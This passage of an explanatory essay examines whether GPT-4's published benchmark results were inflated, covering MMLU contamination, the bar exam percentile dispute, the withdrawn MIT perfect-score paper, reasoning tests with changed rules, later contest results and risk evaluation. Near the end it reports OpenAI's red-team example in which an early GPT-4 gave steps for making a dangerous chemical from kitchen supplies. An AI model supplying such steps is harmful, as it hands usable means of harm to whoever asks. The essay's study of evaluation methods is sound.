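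MMLU is the benchmark on which outsiders came closest to showing that GPT-4 had trained on test questions, so it matters how much contamination could have raised its score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* estimates that contamination raised later models' accuracy on MMLU by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject area. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, accuracy fell by 7 points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Indirect wording probably makes a question harder for anyone, so these drops are more of an upper limit on the effect of contamination.

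If GPT-4 gained a similar amount, its true MMLU score would have been a little above 80% instead of 86.4%. Its lead over GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0%, would probably have changed less. GPT-3.5 reproduced 52% of the hidden options and GPT-4 reproduced 57%, so they had apparently seen much the same questions. GPT-4 may have gained more from them because it is larger, but that is unlikely to explain most of its 16-point lead.

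## Were the bar exam percentile and the perfect MIT score sound?

In 2023, critics challenged two of GPT-4's best-known results, mostly on grounds other than contamination. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 placed around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and a group of academics had announced that it earned a perfect score on MIT coursework. GPT-4 did pass the bar exam, but it probably ranked nearer the 60th percentile among first-time test takers. The perfect MIT score was unsound because the test included questions that nobody could have answered.

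### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours over two days. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave it to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito are legal scholars, and their co-authors, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo, worked at Casetext.

| Part | Task | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
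| Multiple choice | 200 questions in seven areas of law | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | Six legal problems | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance test | Two memos based on supplied documents | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | | 400 | 297 | 213 |

States set the pass mark between 260 and 273. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 was 298, one point higher.

A program marked the multiple-choice answers. Katz and colleagues ran the questions several times with different prompts and settings and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, compared with 68% for the average student on the examiners' practice platform.

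For the written half of the bar exam, the researchers gave GPT-4 each essay problem one sub-question at a time because they had found that this produced more detailed answers. Two of the four authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, then agreed on a grade out of six for each answer, using sample "good" answers that state bars publish. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance test, where a 4 usually counts as passing.

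Katz and colleagues had OpenAI check every question against the training data. OpenAI's substring match found none of them, so its table lists the bar exam at 0% contamination. For the written half, the dates are better evidence than the search, since those questions came from the July 2022 exam, ten months after the training cutoff. The multiple-choice questions came from a practice exam of past official questions, released in 2021 by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor had inferred that GPT-4 took a fresh exam, but only the written questions were new. The NCBE sells the practice exam through resellers, so verbatim copies may have been scarce online, but OpenAI's search would have missed a reworded copy on a study site.

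### Where the 90th percentile came from

The NCBE doesn't publish percentiles, so anyone who wants one has to convert the score using another source. OpenAI's technical report cited no such source for the bar exam. In a March 2023 draft, Katz and colleagues had said in a footnote that a chart from a recent exam would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. The chart came from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

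The same bar exam score earns a higher percentile in February than in July, because most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, gives the numbers for Illinois. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people taking the exam were repeaters. The median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart and 282 on a July chart. A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in February and the 70th in July.

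Even in July, about 23% of test-takers nationally are repeaters. Martínez therefore estimated how first-time takers alone would be distributed, assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same average, so the average total is 287.6. For the spread, he used the pass mark and first-time pass rate in New York, the state with the most examinees:

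standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the pass mark, calculated from the share of people who failed. His tables imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That removed the bottom 31% of first-time takers, so GPT-4's percentile among the rest was (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about the 45th percentile.

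| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the whole exam among those who passed, but his tables and the calculation above both give the 45th. The estimates could easily be off by a few points, since they combine a national average with one state's pass rate. His 15th percentile estimate is probably a little too low, because he removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, some of whom would have passed with a strong multiple-choice score.

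First-time takers are the fairest group for a claim about "test-takers", because nobody is counted twice. For a claim about lawyers, Martínez prefers those who passed. Either comparison may flatter GPT-4, because many people stop preparing once they expect to pass. They gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so their scores don't show how well they could do if a high score mattered. Martínez gave this reason at a bar association course that Alexander (2024) describes in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

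Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion. They told Reuters that the 90th percentile was conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which by anecdotal accounts had hurt law students' learning. Neither point answers the objection about repeat takers. Discarding high essay scores affects the score of 297, but Martínez calculated his percentiles from that score and changed only the comparison group. The July chart he used was from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. Katz and Bommarito's complaint about emphasis was fair, because their draft was about the score and mentioned the percentile only in passing, while OpenAI put the percentile on its website.

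### How reliable were the essay grades?

Martínez found no fault with the multiple-choice score. He bought the same questions and ran GPT-4 on them 50 times, and it got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% originally. But the score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when he added sample questions with explained answers. Those scores are at about the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers.

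The written half is less certain. GPT-4 had done poorly on other exams that involve writing. It was no higher than the 44th percentile on either AP English exam and around the 54th on GRE Writing, and it had not reached a higher percentile than GPT-3.5 on any of the three. A jump of 80 percentile points on the bar exam, where half the marks are for writing, was therefore surprising.

Martínez lists several ways in which Katz and colleagues departed from official grading. Bar examiners have a detailed guide to each question, train for the job, and first grade 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, so that they all apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues reported no rubric and no training in bar exam grading, and they knew which answers were GPT-4's. The "good" answers they used for comparison came from people who had passed in Maryland, but the state doesn't say what grades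 those answers received.

Blind grading would have been especially valuable because two of the study's four authors worked for Casetext, which had a commercial interest in a high score. LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reports that Casetext had just launched CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant, and confirmed that it ran on GPT-4.

The published points also suggest a shortcut in the scoring. They fit a simple proportional conversion:

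4.2 / 6 × 120 = 84 points for the essays

4.2 / 6 × 80 = 56 points for the performance test

Examiners instead scale the written grades so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores. The shortcut gives sensible results near the pass mark, where a grade of 4 becomes 133 points out of 200, close to half of the usual passing total of 270. Further from the pass mark, its results could be too high or too low.

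Small differences in grading have a large effect on the percentile. Martínez calculates that 9 fewer points on the written half, about a quarter of a grade on the six-point scale, would lower GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers. If the graders were a quarter of a grade too harsh, GPT-4 belonged at about the 62nd percentile. Katz and colleagues say they tried to err on the strict side, and that outside lawyers who saw samples gave the same or higher grades.

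The claim that GPT-4 passed is much less likely to be wrong. Its score would have fallen below 270 only if it had lost about 27 points, which would require an average grade of 3.4 instead of 4.2. Martínez agrees that only wildly inaccurate grading could have produced a false pass. Katz and colleagues also published GPT-4's written answers with their grades, so trained bar examiners could regrade them without OpenAI's help.

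### A perfect score at MIT

On 15 June 2023, Iddo Drori of Boston University posted a paper with 14 co-authors, several of them at MIT. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) described a set of 4,550 questions from problem sets and exams in 30 MIT courses. (EECS is electrical engineering and computer science.) It reported that GPT-4 had solved all of 288 randomly chosen questions that didn't involve images.

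GPT-4 reached 100% in stages, as the researchers added more elaborate prompting:

| Prompt | Marked correct |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90% |
| With similar questions and their solutions as worked examples | 93% |
| With an instruction to reason step by step as well | 95% |
| With a round of self-criticism as well | 97% |
| With instructions to answer as an expert as well | 100% |

GPT-4 also did the grading, by comparing each answer with the official solution.

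The paper spread quickly on Twitter. Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT seniors in electrical engineering and computer science, read it the next morning. By their account, they doubted the methods within an hour and the questions within two. They went through the published data and code and posted a critique.

The critics found that at least 10 of the 288 questions, about 4% of the test, could not be answered from the information given. The highest legitimate score was therefore about 96.5%, which GPT-4 had already reached before the last stage of prompting. Another 14 questions were duplicates, according to Proginn's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!*, a Chinese-language account of the critique.

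The worked examples made the problem worse. For each test question, the researchers put the three most similar questions from their collection into the prompt, along with the solutions. This technique is normal and doesn't necessarily reveal the answer, but if the collection contains near-copies of the test question, the search will tend to find them. In some prompts, the worked example was essentially the test question with its answer. Chowdhuri and colleagues compared GPT-4 to a student who gets the answers just before the test.

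The students' third objection was to repeated prompting. The program had GPT-4 answer a question and then grade its own answer against the official solution. If the grade was "correct", the program stopped. Otherwise it tried the next kind of prompt and had GPT-4 grade the new answer. The score could rise with each stage but never fall, because the program prompted GPT-4 again only after an answer was marked wrong. A model asked to criticize its own answer sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and this procedure ruled out such losses.

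Repeated grading also explains how an impossible question could end up marked correct. If the grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in five and the attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one bad answer is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten (1 − 0.8^n after n attempts). Real attempts at the same question would be similar, so the true figures would be lower, but the chance still grows with every retry.

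The code also had plain mistakes. Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023) mentions typos that changed the prompts and swapped inputs in the function for asking a question without examples, which led GPT-4 to give confused answers.

The students then reran the simplest version of the test, with no worked examples, and graded the answers themselves with help from PhD-level volunteers. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were mostly correct or invalid. Analytics India Magazine reported 62.5%, which is exactly 60 out of 96, so it probably comes from the same answers with a few borderline ones counted as correct. Both figures are far below the paper's 90%. With 96 questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

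That gap can't come from leaked answers, because this version of the test had no worked examples. The most likely cause is lenient grading by GPT-4, although the students hadn't finished checking their own grades and their prompts may have differed from the originals. If so, the automatic grading inflated the score by more than all the elaborate prompting, which added only 10 points.

On 24 June, nine days after posting the paper, Drori withdrew it. The withdrawal note says only that the group had not received permission to release the data or the model trained on it. The same day, three of the co-authors, MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, wrote in a statement quoted by Wccftech that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed correcting. They ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree."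 According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarizes a Chronicle of Higher Education article, Solar-Lezama later said that Drori had assured him MIT's instructors had given permission to use their course materials, when they hadn't.

The claim of a perfect MIT score was wrong about GPT-4, but newer models have come much closer to achieving one. MIT has since reported that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments, according to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*.

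### Leaks through the prompt and through training

Contamination changes the model itself, so it can affect every later test, no matter how researchers phrase the prompt. OpenAI can't easily undo it without retraining the model.

A leak through the prompt doesn't change the model. It puts the answer in the prompt itself, so the model only has to copy it. This can raise a score far more than a page seen once in training, and it works equally well on questions written after the training cutoff. Neither a comparison of old and new questions nor OpenAI's search of its training data would detect it. But anyone who has the prompts can find the leak by reading them, then fix it by deleting the examples and rerunning the test.

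The grading loop also leaked information about the correct answers. Even if GPT-4 never saw the official solution while answering, the program used that solution to decide which answers to keep and which to replace. This gave GPT-4 further attempts after a wrong answer, which a student taking an exam doesn't get.

The arguments about Codeforces and the exams went on for years, but the MIT dispute was over in days because the students had the questions, the prompts and the code. Martínez needed only public statistics and a practice exam that anyone could buy. Neither Martínez nor the students had to know what was in GPT-4's training data.

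### What an exam for people takes for granted

Even an uncontaminated, correctly scored exam may lack construct validity for a language model, meaning that it may not measure the ability it is taken to measure. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for people lack construct validity when a model takes them.

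A bar exam samples a tiny part of what a lawyer does. Examiners accept this because someone who can reason through a contracts question can probably also read an unfamiliar contract. A person has to reason about a new question, having seen a few thousand practice questions at most and being unable to remember them all. A language model may have read far more legal text and practice material than any student. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will have seen something close to almost any exam question, and can therefore get by with much shallower reasoning than a person would need.

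On this view, the usual idea of contamination is too narrow. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's daily work, so training on other bar exam questions could make a model look more useful than it is, even if none of them appears on the test. Narayanan and Kapoor add that professional exams, especially the bar exam, overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. Martínez similarly argues that although the exam is closed-book for people, GPT-4 has absorbed so much text that it effectively takes it open-book.

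GPT-4's results partly support this argument. Among first-time takers, it scored at the 79th percentile on multiple choice and the 42nd on the written half, which is closer to what lawyers do. Martínez expects people's scores on the two halves to be highly correlated. If they are, a strong multiple-choice score is weaker evidence of good legal writing for GPT-4 than for a person, unless the graders were too harsh.

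The performance test is evidence against the strong form of the argument. It is set in fictional states, provides all the law the test-taker needs, and comes with a warning against relying on outside knowledge. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to find it harder than the essays, because the model would have to set aside real law it had learned. GPT-4 scored 4.2 on both. The performance test questions also dated from after the training cutoff. The same two people graded both parts, so the doubts about the essay grades apply here too, but a model that could only retrieve legal knowledge should have done much worse.

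Narayanan and Kapoor also mention an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Changing some details of a business school exam question fooled ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, though the changes wouldn't fool a person. A reader commented under their post that GPT-4 answered the same question correctly every time in a brief trial. Sensitivity to wording may therefore be a weakness of particular models more than a permanent difference between models and people.

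Defenders of the exams can concede most of this and still find them useful for comparing models with each other. Katz and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice exam to a series of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 8.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 22.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 23.9% |
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3) | 34.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT | 49.2% |
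| GPT-4 | 75.7% |

The dispute over percentiles doesn't affect GPT-4's 26-point lead over ChatGPT, because that lead doesn't depend on any human comparison group. Martínez also calls the improvement impressive. By his estimate, GPT-3.5 was at only the 2nd percentile among first-time takers, so the jump to GPT-4 was 60 percentile points instead of OpenAI's 80.

This is a good reply, but it has limits. A rising score shows that newer models are better at bar exam questions, but they may not have improved as much at legal work. The score also doesn't always measure legal ability. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores 8.5% is probably failing to answer in the required form, and the first gains in the table may reflect better instruction-following. Comparing models this way also requires that they had similar exposure to the questions. That is plausible for GPT-3.5 and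 GPT-4, which had the same training cutoff, but it can't be assumed for models from different companies.

The models also have to take the same test under the same conditions, and the MIT paper fails this requirement too. Zhang, Florin and colleagues presented GPT-4's perfect score alongside their finding that GPT-3.5 could solve a third of the curriculum. But the GPT-3.5 figure was for the entire curriculum, while GPT-4 got elaborate prompting on 288 selected questions.

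## Did the failures on new problems show that GPT-4 could only recall?

Some critics argued that because GPT-4 had seen the old problems, it could not reason, and a few extended this conclusion to language models in general. The claim that GPT-4 had seen the old problems is well supported for Codeforces, but it doesn't imply either conclusion. A model with memorized answers and a weak ability to solve problems would show much the same steep drop on new problems as one with memorized answers and no such ability.

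The answer also depends on what "reason" means. If it means working out an answer the model hasn't stored, one clear case would refute the claim. If it means applying a rule reliably wherever the rule holds, GPT-4 could fall short of that standard and still solve many new problems.

On the weaker meaning, GPT-4 already had some successes, solving about 12% of the easy new Codeforces problems and 38% of the new LeetCode problems. A critic could reply that those problems resembled old ones, but that objection is harder to make about a task whose rules have changed so that the familiar answer is wrong.

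### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered eleven tasks in this way for *Reasoning or Reciting?* and gave both versions to the March 2023 release of GPT-4. In one altered task, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where counting goes straight from 8 to 10. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83.

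GPT-4 might have failed only because it misunderstood the new rules, so the researchers also asked an easier question about each one. For base 9, they asked which number comes right after a given number. GPT-4 got at least 90% of these questions right on every task below. The scores are for prompts that told it to think step by step, and the guessing rates follow from the form of the questions.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Guessing |
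|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | under 1% |
| Predict what a Python program prints | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | near 0% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 33% |
| Complete a triple in the card game SET | Opposite rule for one attribute | 100% | 61% | 10% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 50% |

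GPT-4 did worse under every changed rule here, often much worse, but it usually stayed well above chance. The exception was chess, where its score of 53.6% on 400 openings was within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing, even though it could always name the squares where the swapped pieces started. Whatever it knew about legal openings seems to have been tied to the normal starting position.

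An early version of Anthropic's Claude shows roughly what pure recitation would look like. When not told to think step by step, it got 99.8% of the sums right in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9. GPT-4 got 23.4% in base 9 under the same conditions. That is a poor score, but a model that only knew the base-10 answers couldn't have reached it.

GPT-4's accuracy on base 9 sums rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included sixteen worked examples. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand test sums, so GPT-4 must have been applying the method they illustrated. I think this is the study's strongest evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could only recall.

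GPT-4 still did better at addition in familiar number bases. Without step-by-step prompting, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base 11. A model with a single general procedure for addition should have scored about the same in all three.

Wu and colleagues also took the drop in accuracy on longer numbers as a sign of memorization. From two-digit to four-digit sums, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. But to get 83% of the four-digit sums right in base 10, GPT-4 was presumably calculating, because there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers and the training text can hardly have included most of those sums.

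The researchers concede that people might also do worse in base 9 if they had to hurry, but expect them to do as well as in base 10 when they have time to think and revise. They describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum, a view that fits GPT-4's scores better than either extreme.

### Common and rare versions of a task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the fact that GPT-4 learned by predicting the next word of internet text. They expected it to do better on tasks that are common in such text than on equally simple tasks that are rare. They tested the June 2023 release, with these results among others:

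| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | about 50% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Write a sentence in Pig Latin | Normal ending, "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13% |
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Celsius to Fahrenheit, 9/5 x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |

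A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. Anyone who understood the method could do all three. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in texts about ciphers, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored below 3% on every shift except 1, 3 and 13.

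The results on the rare versions are the best evidence for the critics. GPT-4 scored at or near zero on several of them, so "worse but above chance" describes the changed-rule experiments better than it describes these results.

GPT-4 was far worse at sorting into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order, and the researchers estimated that the reverse order is about 150 times rarer online. Sorting numbers served as a control, because texts mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so sorting backwards was evidently not the difficulty.

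A score of zero doesn't always mean that GPT-4 recited a memorized answer. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2, and the standard Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion would have given 622.4. GPT-4's answer looks more like a miscalculation than recall.

Most of the prompts also made the tasks harder than necessary by asking for an answer without any working. McCoy and colleagues argue only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that the models can't do them. They point to earlier work in which step-by-step prompting substantially improved results on a task much like joining letters.

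Their study even contains evidence against pure recall. GPT-4 correctly reversed the order of the words in a list 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, and 53% of the time when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Nobody had published those jumbles for GPT-4 to memorize. The gap suggests that it relied on what a sentence usually looks like, though its 53% score on the jumbles suggests that it could often reverse the words without that help.

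Melanie Mitchell's reworded exam question, which GPT-3.5 got wrong but GPT-4 reportedly got right, is a much smaller piece of evidence. She wrote it after ChatGPT came out, more than a year after GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized it. One question is weak evidence about GPT-4's reasoning, but the result shows the risk of generalizing from one model's mistake to all language models.

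### Science problems written for the test

Altered tasks are artificial, so it also matters how GPT-4 did on new problems of an ordinary kind. Between June and August 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson gave it 105 original science and mathematics problems at high school and college level (*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, 2023). They let GPT-4 use either Wolfram Alpha, an online service that does calculations and looks up facts, or Code Interpreter, which runs Python programs that GPT-4 writes.

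A follow-up, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), gives the 2023 results for each set of problems:

| Set | Problems | Fully right with Wolfram Alpha | Fully right with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 6 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 28 | 31 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 13 | 12 |
| All | 105 | 47 | 53 |

GPT-4 therefore got about half of the problems entirely right. But an original problem can still have a familiar answer. One problem in *“Motivated” Numerical Science Problems* (Aaronson and Davis, 2023) was to work out how big a black hole the Earth would make if it collapsed. GPT-4 correctly answered 8.87 millimeters, but Aaronson and Davis note that a simple Google search turns up the same figure.

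Recall explains less of GPT-4's performance on another problem, which was to calculate how much time an airliner would save between New York and Tel Aviv if it could fly through a straight tunnel in the Earth. GPT-4 used Wolfram Alpha to look up the Earth's diameter and the surface distance between the cities, calculated the tunnel's length, and answered about 49 minutes. The authors' answer was about 52, and they accepted the difference.

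With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 answered that the tunnel would save no time and was slightly longer than the normal route, which is impossible for a straight line. Its program had calculated the tunnel's length with a formula for distance over the surface, so it had compared the surface route with itself. GPT-4 described the result as surprising and attributed it to the Earth not being a perfect sphere.

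The tools did the arithmetic, so these scores overstate what GPT-4 could do alone. On a problem about Stirling's approximation, a formula for estimating factorials, GPT-4 without tools set up the right formulas but miscalculated, answering about 3.15 million instead of 30,104. But GPT-4 chose the formulas itself, with or without tools.

On this evidence, GPT-4 could do more than recall. But the criticism that it couldn't be relied on to apply a rule outside familiar settings was right in 2023.

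### Later models on new problems

The claim that language models in general can only recall has become much harder to defend since then. Live contests are a good way to test it, because the organizers keep the problems secret until the contest starts.

The change showed up early in Codeforces ratings. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a performance rating of 2727 for its o3 model, compared with 392 for GPT-4. raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, warned against taking this to mean that o3 could solve problems rated 2700. A problem is worth fewer points the longer a contestant takes, so a very fast solver can earn a high rating on easier problems. raoxj, a Codeforces user, calculated that o3 could have reached 2727 in Division 1 contests by always solving problems rated 1600 to 1700 and solving those rated 2100 to 2400 about 60–80%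 of the time. Even the easiest of these are rated well above the 800-rated problems that GPT-4 had struggled with.

The *LiveCodeBench Pro* paper of June 2025 gave sceptics some support. Without tools, the best model it tested solved 53% of the medium problems on the first attempt and none of the hard ones. Scores have since risen a lot. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured 83.8% for GLM 5.2 across all the problems they used.

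That number is weaker evidence than the live results because it has the same flaw as GPT-4's scores on old Codeforces problems. The benchmark's original problems had been public for about a year when the 2026 models came out, so those models may have trained on them. Ficek and colleagues removed the benchmark from the data for their own additional training, but they couldn't do the same for other companies' models.

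At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's system had been at the 49th percentile. At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. Willison (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's account that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems within the same five-hour limit as the students. Willison also reports that OpenAI's model could run code but had no internet access.

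Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued in *AetherCode* that language models were still significantly behind the best human programmers. They said models appeared closer than they were because benchmarks had easy problems and tests too weak to catch wrong programs. Neither objection applies to a top-level contest final, where the organizers write hard new problems and check the submitted programs.

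OpenAI entered such a final in July 2026, in an exhibition match against the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) page lists five problems, worth 8,300 points in total. OpenAI's system solved all five without internet access, while the best human scored 4,300. There were two problems that none of the twelve finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Two hours in, the system had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of them. A system looking up stored solutions would be unlikely to fail repeatedly and take that long.

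Ficek and colleagues ran their own system on the IOI problems in August 2026, before the organizers made them public. The system had the same time limit as the contestants and no more internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The human champion, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure also reported in Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

Much of its strength came from repeated attempts. In the general version of the method, the model writes up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses the scores to write better ones. It can do this for five rounds, because it gets 50 submissions per problem, the same as human contestants. On the 2025 problems, this raised the larger model's score from 304 to 502. The method relies on trial and error, but it isn't recall, since there were no published solutions to the 2026 problems.

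The pattern also appears in mathematics. In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got the first perfect AI score in July 2026.

These systems are still built on language models, though a critic could say they are too different from GPT-4 to count because they make many attempts, run code and spend hours on a problem. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the AtCoder system as a model with a little added software that lets it use more computation. If such a system can solve problems that a room of the world's best programmers cannot, the claim that language models can only recall is wrong.

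The same differences are a reason not to draw conclusions about GPT-4 in 2023 from these results. A contest win in 2026 doesn't show whether GPT-4's training text contained the LSAT questions it answered, or how many points they added to its score. A model can be good at new problems and still have an inflated score on old ones. Later models' successes therefore don't refute the claim that GPT-4 had seen the old Codeforces problems, which was always the claim that mattered for judging GPT-4's published scores.

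## What did undisclosed training data mean for judging GPT-4's risks?

OpenAI's secrecy about the training data weakened the evidence that GPT-4 was capable more than the evidence that it was safe. The most reassuring safety result of March 2023 was that GPT-4 failed when outside testers checked whether it could replicate autonomously, and leaked answers can't explain a failure. But the testers had only early versions of the model and couldn't train them further.

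### From a test score to a judgement about risk

Judging risk from a benchmark score takes several steps. GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval's problems, so it can presumably write short programs. Someone then has to decide whether that ability would help a criminal with little skill write malware, and whether it would help enough to matter. In 2023, outsiders could check only parts of this reasoning.

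| Assumption | What outsiders could check | What they had to take from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The questions were new to GPT-4 | Questions with reliable dates | The search of the training data |
| The score shows the best GPT-4 can do | Other prompts, on the public version | Results from versions that the public couldn't use |
| The tested model is the released one | Very little | Which version took which test |
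| The ability is, or isn't, enough to cause harm | The general argument | What the hired experts found |

OpenAI ran HumanEval, MMLU and the other traditional benchmarks on the base model but released a post-trained version.

Testers can overestimate an ability if the answers leaked into the training data, or underestimate it if their testing is weak. GPT-4's accuracy at adding in base 9 went from 39% to 88% when researchers put worked examples in the prompt, so a tester who tried only the plain question would have badly underestimated this ability. For dangerous abilities, underestimating is usually the worse mistake, because a developer may release a model without noticing what it can do. Overestimating can also do harm, because a hospital or law firm that believes an inflated exam score may trust the model with work it can't do.

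Some dangers are the same whether the model is recalling or reasoning. In one of OpenAI's published examples, an expert asked an early version of GPT-4 how to make a dangerous chemical with kitchen supplies, and it produced the steps. Those steps could have come from a document in the training data, and they would have been just as usable if they had.

Contamination can also inflate scores that are meant to show a model is safe. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5. Most of the improvement came from post-training, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it hadn't checked the post-training data for TruthfulQA questions. In a test by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced fewer of TruthfulQA's hidden answer options than the much smaller Mistral 7B did, which is some evidence against a leak.

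One way to keep test questions from leaking into training data is to keep them private. OpenAI did this with its own factuality test, on which GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5. But nobody outside OpenAI could rerun that test or judge whether its questions were good. Outsiders have to take a private test's results on trust unless someone other than the developer holds the questions.

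### The HumanEval forecast

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's HumanEval results before it finished training the model. It argued that knowing a model's capabilities in advance "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment." If a developer can predict from small models what a large one will be able to do, it can prepare safeguards or decide not to train the large one.

The forecast extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. With C as the computing power used in training, OpenAI fitted the curve

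−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants estimated from the small models. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero, which means that pass rates approach 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and made a prediction for each group. The only group it charted was the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It wrote that the others came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

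OpenAI's substring match had flagged a quarter of HumanEval's problems, but the forecast still predicted the score well. If the small models had trained on the same leaked problems, the leak raised their scores too, and the fitted curve already included its effect. That would also make the curve less useful for forecasting ability, because it can accurately predict an inflated score.

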